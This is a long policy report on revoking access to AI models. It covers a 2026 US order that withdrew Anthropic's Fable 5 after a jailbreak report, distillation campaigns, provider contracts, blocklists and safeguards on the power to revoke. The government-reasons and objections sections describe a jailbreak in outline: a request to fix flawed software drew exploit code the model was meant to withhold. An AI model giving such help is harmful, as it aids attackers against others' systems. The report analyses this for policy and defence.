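Every user lost both models, while Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The order was supposed to protect American security, so sending American companies' work to Chinese models was presumably unintended.

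Switching to Opus 4.8 was the obvious alternative, but some customers may not have known they needed to, because some programs automatically adopt a provider's latest model. If the complaint sorter did so, it could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June without anyone at the firm choosing the new model. National Law Review advised companies to search their software for such settings, and to check whether another model met their own rules before sending work to it.

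The withdrawal also hurt people who used the models for defence. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that no real risk justified taking the best models away from defenders.

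Security partners outside the United States waited longest. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, and when the government lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic said it was still working with officials to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Nolan reports no specific harm to patients, and the model was only three days old, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it.

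### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later gave the fullest public explanation. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls.

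The partner was apparently Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about this, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Constantin (2026), *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. At least five other companies called officials, Axios reports.

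Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little obvious commercial reason to want them switched off. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It is unclear whether Amazon wanted the models withdrawn or only the flaw fixed.

Worries about China may have contributed. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised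 Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing dangerous. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

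If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep anything in Amazon's report from attackers, because they could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

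A method that gets a model to do something harmless but forbidden might also work for something harmful, and the few examples tested can't rule that out. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch. That is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, though the testers had also missed Amazon's method.

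Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". No company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost any new release. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they follow a transparent process set out in law.

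A source familiar with the government's thinking said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But a fix within 90 minutes would have been difficult. Programmers routinely ask models to find and repair flaws in code, so a hurried block on such requests would have stopped a lot of legitimate work. The classifier Anthropic eventually trained blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Even this classifier wrongly flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

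A voluntary pause was more realistic. Users would still have lost access to Fable 5, but Anthropic could have decided when to bring it back and would not have had to shut out its foreign employees.

### How the models came back

The partial return began on 26 June, when a letter let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the next day it was still setting up access for the approved organisations.

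The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", using the term more broadly than for a control on a provider's servers.

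Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, share reports of serious jailbreaks quickly, and keep a team on duty around the clock to receive those reports. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it.

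By the company's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of the four questions. An agreed scale might not have changed the government's mind on 12 June, but the two sides could have argued about the same questions.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds a little later. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* puts the suspension at 19 days, about 100 times as long as the shutdown had taken. The technical work of restoring access took very little of that time, since the public had the model back the day after the controls ended. The rest was spent reviewing Amazon's report, building the new classifier and negotiating.

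### Withdrawing a model over extraction

None of the extraction campaigns disclosed in 2026 is publicly known to have led to a worldwide revocation of access. The providers relied on narrower measures, mainly account bans. A jailbreak prompted the June order, which is the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review.

The June case suggests that withdrawing a model because of an extraction alarm would usually do more harm than good. In the earlier example, honest customers lost $100 million. If 200 million people had access to Fable 5, an average loss of 50 cents each would reach that total. Many of them had probably never tried the model, and the rest had used it for three days at most. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would cost far more per customer.

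The benefit would also be smaller than it looks. Distillers could have switched to Opus 4.8 on the evening of 12 June, as honest customers did, or to another company's model. They would also have kept the answers they had already saved. At Alibaba's peak rate, they could have collected almost 9 million in the three days before the shutdown.

A provider that decided to withdraw a model would need every seller to act. If one cloud company took a day longer than the others, an extractor with an account there could query the model for another day as fast as the account's limits allowed, knowing that access was about to end. Honest customers elsewhere would already have lost their access. The provider would therefore want to instruct all its sellers privately and at the same moment, and announce the withdrawal only after they had finished.

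The provider would also need to decide in advance what conditions would allow it to restore the model. Anthropic could test its new classifier against a known technique and report that it blocked over 99% of attempts. A provider could similarly test a fix for a flaw that exposes hidden reasoning or a layer of the model. Ordinary distillation has no single technique to block, so a provider that withdrew a model to stop it might never reach a point where restoring the model was clearly safe.

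Anthropic could use its records from June to study how distillers react to a withdrawal. Nobody could use Fable 5 through the public service for 19 days, whatever accounts they held, so the company could check whether the accounts it later linked to campaigns switched to Opus 4.8, became inactive, or came back on 1 July. A quick switch to Opus would mean that withdrawing one model mostly moves extraction to the next best. Inactivity would be harder to interpret, because the operators might have gone to another provider whose records Anthropic can't see.

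## Who can order a revocation and who can contest it

A provider that suspects data extraction usually decides alone whether to revoke access, using records that outsiders can't inspect. The customer may find out only when its requests start to fail. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered a revocation, and Anthropic and the companies that sold its models had to carry it out.

### Authority inside the provider

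Under a provider's contracts, the power to suspend access belongs to the company as a whole. The standard agreements of four large companies, compared below, don't name the employees who may use it or require a second person to agree. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) makes the company's Safeguards Team responsible for detecting violations. It lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible responses, but doesn't specify who chooses between them. The notice to Belo mentioned a staff review, so a person takes part in at least some suspensions.

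A provider's staff know more than anyone else about a customer's traffic, but often very little about its business. Analysts have an incentive to revoke access when they are unsure, because they may have to explain a large extraction campaign they missed to executives or officials, while a small customer cut off by mistake can rarely prove it. Sales staff have an incentive to keep access open, because revoking it loses them a paying customer.

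Automated tools can act against a customer only in the ways the provider's staff allow. Google Cloud's agreement lets Google log a customer's prompts if automated tools detect possible abuse of a generative AI service, but solely to check whether a violation has occurred. A false alarm at this stage reduces the customer's privacy but doesn't interrupt their service. However, other clauses let Google suspend a customer immediately, so the agreement doesn't guarantee human review before every suspension.

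### What the contracts allow

The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, Google Cloud's agreement as of April 2026, and the June 2026 customer agreement of Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2026).

| Company | Main grounds for suspension | Notice and reasons | Fees | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable belief in a violation, a risk to the service, a legal prohibition or a material rise in costs | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Separate terms cover prepaid credit | None for the consequences of a suspension |
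| OpenAI | A violation, a legal requirement or a Security Emergency | Reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, with exceptions | Mostly non-refundable | Usually no lost profits, and at most 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud | An uncorrected breach of the acceptable use policy, or an immediate need to protect the service or obey the law | 24 hours to correct a breach of that policy. After an immediate suspension, reasons on request | All fees owed fall due if the contract ends | No lost profits, and at most 12 months' fees |
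| AWS | Reasonable determination of a security risk, possible liability, possible fraud or a material breach | Notice at the moment of suspension | The customer owes whatever AWS bills for the suspended period | Nothing for unavailability, and at most 12 months' fees for the service concerned |

OpenAI's current customers may have different rights, because a newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

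Before terminating a contract for a breach, Anthropic must give the customer 30 days' notice with details of the breach, and the customer can prevent termination by fixing the problem in that time. A suspension has no such requirements and no maximum length, so Anthropic could leave a suspected extractor suspended for months without giving details of the suspected breach.

OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and to restore access once it verifies that the customer has resolved the problem. This helps a firm whose key was stolen, because it can replace the key. It helps the complaint sorter's owners less if OpenAI wrongly suspects them of distillation, because they have no distillation to stop. In its *Business Terms*, which the services agreement appears to have replaced, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let customers resolve an issue before a suspension.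 In the suspension clause of May 2025, it promises only to try to notify them first.

A Google customer's rights depend on which Google service it uses. A Google Cloud customer may get 24 hours to correct a violation, but Google can suspend it immediately for opening several accounts to get around usage limits. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require developers who use the Gemini API directly to also accept Google's general API terms. Those terms let Google suspend access "without notice" if it reasonably believes that a customer is violating them. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in September 2026 Google Cloud also gained the right to terminate a contract immediately if it reasonably considers a material breach impossible to fix.

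These contracts leave the customer with most of the cost of a wrongful suspension. Suppose the complaint sorter's owners pay $400 a month and lose $5,000 of business during one. Three of the agreements exclude claims for lost profits, at least in ordinary cases, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. Even without those exclusions, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit the claim to $4,800. A provider can therefore easily ignore the customer's losses when it decides whether to revoke access.

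The liability limits in OpenAI's terms also favour OpenAI. A customer that breaks the usage rules is no longer protected against claims for indirect losses, so OpenAI could try to recover lost profits from a customer that extracted data. A wrongly suspended customer could claim lost profits only in exceptional cases, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct by OpenAI.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company that sells another developer's model can cut off a customer itself, but it may not know that the same prompts are reaching the developer through other sellers. It also earns money from the customer's use and may offer a competing model. Google, for example, sells Claude alongside its own models.

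Cloud companies sell many services besides AI, and AWS reserves the right to suspend "any portion or all" of them. A firm suspected of distillation could in principle lose its website and databases along with its access to the model. AWS's service terms give customers two business days to remove prohibited content before AWS acts, but that rule covers material customers store on AWS and may not apply to suspicious use of a model.

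In February 2026, Google restricted subscribers who had used third-party tools with its AI services. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* reports that users lost access without warning, in some cases to Gmail and Google Workspace as well. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed a "massive increase" in malicious use of the company's coding platform, Antigravity. Even if Google was right about the tools, cutting off users' email did nothing more to protect Antigravity. A provider with many products should suspend access to each one separately unless the same fraud affects all of them.

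### When the suspect is a rival

A provider that enforces its ban on building competing products has to judge its own competitors, and it may benefit from judging them guilty. In the earlier decision rule, the provider compared the extraction it would prevent with the harm to an honest customer. Let G be what the provider gains when a rival loses access, whether or not the suspicion is right. If the provider counts that gain, it will revoke when

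pL + G > (1 − p)C

and therefore when

p > (C − G) / (C + L)

If C and L are both $5,000, a gain (G) of $3,000 from revoking lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. If G is larger than C, the provider benefits from revoking even without any suspicion.

Two decisions by Anthropic in 2025 show how hard it is to separate these motives. In June, Windsurf, which made a code editor, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save its limited computing capacity for lasting partners. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Its chief executive at the time was Mohan, who later defended Google's restrictions.

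The Windsurf dispute was about competition and capacity rather than data extraction. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, but Windsurf depended on Claude and had only a few days to find another supplier. In its current standard terms, Anthropic promises 30 days' notice when it ends a contract without alleging a breach, although large customers often negotiate their own terms.

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken the ban on building competing services by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rival models is standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

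The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's staff could have used Claude both to write software and to compare it with their own model. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell how much of each they did. The rule is also vague about comparisons. If a test shows a laboratory that Claude writes better code than its own model, the laboratory will probably try to improve that model, so even an honest benchmark can help build a competing product.

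In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from its services if they were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use distillation to build rival models. The rule doesn't require Anthropic to show that a customer has extracted anything, so it is easier to apply consistently than a judgment about whether traffic looks like extraction. But it would also exclude a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that had only used Claude to sort complaints. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that immediate commercial gain wasn't its only motive.

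Anthropic also has a political interest in its accusations. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company urged the US government to tighten export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Evidence of extraction supports that argument, and tighter controls would make it harder for those rivals to compete. This interest is a good reason to have someone without a stake in the outcome check the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence false.

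### Government orders

American export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national. National Law Review notes that sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a general rule, and it used a letter for the June order.

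The government may know things that a provider doesn't, such as a customer's ties to a foreign intelligence service, but it sees little of the API traffic. Besides the danger of one model, officials may care about looking firm on China, avoiding blame for an attack, or gaining leverage over a company in other negotiations.

A company has few ways to contest such an order in time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the court review that applies to federal agencies. The company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it could face severe penalties if it ignores the order while a court considers the case. The newsletter johanosteyn points out that Anthropic had no process for challenging the June directive before complying.

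It is also uncertain whether answering a prompt counts as an export. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export. The department might treat AI models differently, because they provide new technical information rather than the use of a machine. The June case didn't settle the question, because Anthropic complied and the government lifted the order 18 days later.

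Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it wants the law to set out a process for blocking unsafe models. The administration presented the order as a last resort.

A month-long hearing would come too late to prevent harm that might happen tonight. But a law could let officials order a revocation within hours and still require them to give the company their evidence within, say, three days and defend the order before a judge within two weeks. Judges and lawyers with security clearance could examine any secret material.

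Customers have even less protection, because the order isn't addressed to them. Anthropic may end a contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. AWS may do so to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so a request that isn't legally binding could be enough.

This is a particular problem for foreign customers, who can't vote for the government that controls their supplier. The European lawmakers who called the power to reimpose controls a kill switch were expressing an older worry. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions, although Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court. A hospital in Lyon could keep an account with a second AI company, but if both companies were American, one order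 could stop both services. A downloadable model on the hospital's own computers would be a safer backup because nobody in Washington could switch it off, though it would probably be weaker.

### Sanctions and bills against distillers

In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). One of its strongest existing tools is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By October the administration had not used the list against Chinese developers over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

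The department doesn't need much evidence to list a company. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Leaving the list is harder, because a committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

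A listing might not stop extraction either. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic found 273 accounts sending Zhipu's requests in June 2026. Operators using false names don't apply for licences, and according to Just Security, listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks to avoid restrictions. A listing does pressure the company behind the accounts, for example by making advanced chips harder to buy.

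Just Security therefore recommends increasing the pressure in stages. After listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the president would declare a national emergency and bar American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training. If the three companies continued, full sanctions would follow, and an American provider would have to cut off any account it could link to them. At each stage, the government would set clear conditions for easing the pressure. Just Security also acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

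Prosecution looks less promising. A court might not accept that a model's answers are trade secrets, because the provider sends them to paying customers. Just Security says computer-fraud law applies more directly when an operator uses fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, but American prosecutors would struggle to bring suspects in China to court.

Congress has considered several bills, including the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which dates from 15 April. It would have the government assess extraction attacks on closed American models, publish a list of the attackers, and authorise Entity List restrictions and sanctions against them, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*,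 and the Center for Data Innovation reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

The bill defines an attack as querying a closed model to copy it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. A customer who openly uses its own name and payment card would probably fall outside this definition, even if the customer broke the provider's rules on training. Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but argues that it needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A security researcher might, for example, open several accounts to test whether a provider's defences work.

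The first names could appear on the list up to 210 days after the bill became law. Moonshot sent its 300,000 relayed requests in ten days, so punishment would come long after such a campaign had ended, and providers would still have to stop active campaigns themselves.

In August, Senator Bill Hagerty and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill with a very similar purpose (Office of Senator Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). It went to the Senate banking committee (U.S. Senate, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026). An October bill is milder and would have the government develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

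Officials would probably depend on the providers for much of their evidence. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in which Senator Schiff's office summarizes another bill, cites Anthropic's count of 24,000 accounts, similar reports from OpenAI and Google, and an accusation by the White House. A company that wanted a rival listed could therefore be the main source of evidence against it. Before publishing a name, the government should examine the original records and let the accused company respond.

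### Shared blocklists

The Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly exchange information, isn't publicly known to have any power over its members' customers. The House bill and a report by the House committee on China both encourage an information-sharing centre with government support, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for changes to the bill to improve industry cooperation. An information-sharing centre could have evidence of more of an extraction campaign than any one provider, but it would have less information about the customers than the providers do, and its members would all have an interest in keeping out new competitors.

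Sharing evidence and sharing a list of customers to cut off have very different consequences. Suppose each of three providers has a 1% chance of wrongly revoking an honest firm's access. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of losing all three would be

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. If all three follow one list with the same error rate, the chance is one in a hundred. Their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent in practice, because unusual traffic looks unusual to everyone, but a common list removes whatever protection the firm had from their separate judgments.

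American law generally lets a company choose its customers, so Anthropic could decide on its own to refuse to serve OpenAI. Courts are much more suspicious when rivals agree to refuse the same customer. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the private telephone and teleprinter lines that a Texas securities dealer depended on for business, and refused to tell the dealer why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law, and gave great weight to the lack of notice, reasons and a hearing.

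An AI blocklist would differ because a court might accept that stopping fraud benefits customers. Courts are also more lenient when the companies acting together lack market power. But the companies developing the strongest models together have a lot of market power, and their list could include a start-up building a competing model. They would face less legal risk if each received the evidence, made its own decision and had no duty to follow the others.

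The card industry shows how a wrongful listing can harm a business. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH of merchants dropped by their payment processors for reasons such as fraud. Other processors check the list before accepting a merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. A merchant that disputes an entry generally has to persuade the processor that added it, even if their relationship has broken down. A similar list for AI providers should give each listed firm a copy of its entry, let an independent person correct it, and delete entries sooner, since internet addresses and stolen keys change hands quickly.

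Contracts also limit what providers may share. OpenAI may share information related to a suspended customer's abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's prompts and answers as confidential, and allow disclosure to its staff, agents and advisers or when the law requires it. Anthropic could therefore breach its contract by sending a suspect's prompts to OpenAI if the suspicion were wrong. Account details such as a payment card aren't customer content under those terms, although privacy law may still protect them.

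### What a wrongly suspended business can demand

European law gives some businesses a right to know why a platform has suspended them, but it probably does little for the complaint sorter. The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 requires online intermediaries to explain a suspension when it takes effect, and usually to give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. Larger intermediaries must also have a free complaints system. But the regulation covers services that help businesses sell to consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. A model provider sells answers to the business itself, so its API almost certainly doesn't qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

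The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content, offers a slightly better prospect of contesting a revocation. It requires services that store users' information to give specific reasons when they suspend a user because that information is illegal or breaks their terms. Services that also publish users' content must offer a complaints procedure, and their users can take disputes to an independent body.

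A customer could argue that a provider stores information on the customer's behalf when it accepts files or batches of requests. But the provider's main service is producing answers, and a distiller's prompts may be acceptable in themselves, since the violation is training a model on the answers. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act for "certain features of Claude.ai", its public chat service, which suggests that it doesn't consider the API covered. So the complaint sorter's owners would be unwise to rely on the Act.

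The remaining way to contest a revocation is through the contract. Irish law governs Anthropic's terms for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and Californian law governs them elsewhere. EU rules on unfair contract terms mainly protect consumers, so a business will often have to accept the limits on liability. Under Anthropic's terms, it must first try to settle the dispute informally for up to 45 days, then take it to an arbitrator in Dublin or San Francisco. OpenAI's informal stage lasts up to 60 days, and a firm that starts losing customers after two weeks can't wait that long.

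A court order might be faster. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for equitable relief, such as an order to restore access during the dispute. The customer would need to show a good case, which is difficult when the provider holds the evidence and needed only a reasonable belief that there was a violation. OpenAI's older terms had a narrower exception to arbitration, mainly for orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which helped OpenAI more than a suspended customer.

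For most businesses, the practical remedy is the provider's own appeal form. A large customer could negotiate for better terms before it signs, such as a named contact, reasons within a day, a decision within three days by someone who wasn't involved in the suspension, and a refund if the suspension was wrongful. The complaint sorter's owners probably can't get those terms, but they can keep an account with another provider and occasionally test that their program works with it.

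### Checks on the power to revoke

Requiring two people to approve a revocation would prevent many mistakes, with modest drawbacks. In the earlier example, single reviewers wrongly confirmed about 500 of the 9,990 flagged honest accounts. If a second reviewer had to agree and made independent mistakes at the same 5% rate, only about 25 honest customers would lose access. Confirmed campaign accounts would fall from 8,550 to about 8,120. The second reviewer would need to review only the roughly 9,000 cases the first had confirmed.

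Two colleagues who see the same evidence will often make the same mistake, so requiring both to approve a revocation would prevent fewer errors than two independent judgments would. A second approval also protects against an employee with a grudge or an intruder with a stolen staff login. It offers little protection against a conflict of interest if both people work for the same company. When the suspect is a direct competitor, an outside lawyer or security firm could give the second approval, and the provider could block the suspicious requests in the meantime.

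An expiry date would stop a temporary suspension from becoming permanent through neglect. A business's access could return after five days unless someone renewed the suspension and wrote down why. However, a busy team might miss the date and let a real extractor back in. Accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards don't need this protection, since their users had no right to access. A government order could expire too. Under a one-week limit, officials would have had to justify the June order again on 19 and 26 June, before they lifted it on 30 June.

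Outside auditors could find out how often a provider makes mistakes, if it logs who ordered each revocation, when, on what evidence and for which accounts. They wouldn't need to examine every case. If 1% of revocations were wrongful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a clean sample would be fairly strong evidence of an error rate below 1%. A sample of that size could also narrow the earlier estimates of Anthropic's wrongful bans, since 0.37% would mean about one mistake in 300 and 15% about 44. Auditors should sample businesses separately, because a few hundred random bans might consist almost entirely of fake personal accounts.

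An independent appeal would help individual customers, for whom an audit may come a year too late. The reviewer could see the provider's evidence in confidence, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal its detection methods to a possible extractor. The decision would have to come within days to be useful. An operator with thousands of accounts might flood the system with appeals, but a refundable deposit of $50 per appeal would require $250,000 up front for 5,000 appeals. The provider could waive the deposit for long-standing customers.

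The authority to close one account should also be separate from the authority to withdraw a model. An analyst on duty might close a trial account alone, while suspending a hospital's account would need a senior manager's approval. Withdrawing a model from everyone could require two executives, one of them responsible for customers rather than security. If a newly discovered flaw were exposing a valuable secret overnight, the duty engineer could switch the model off for an hour. It would then be switched back on unless both executives had agreed to keep it off.

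The software should enforce the same separation. If one tool can close an account or withdraw a model depending on what someone types, a typo or a stolen login could cut off every customer. Global revocation needs its own tool and credentials, and the automated detector should not have access to either.
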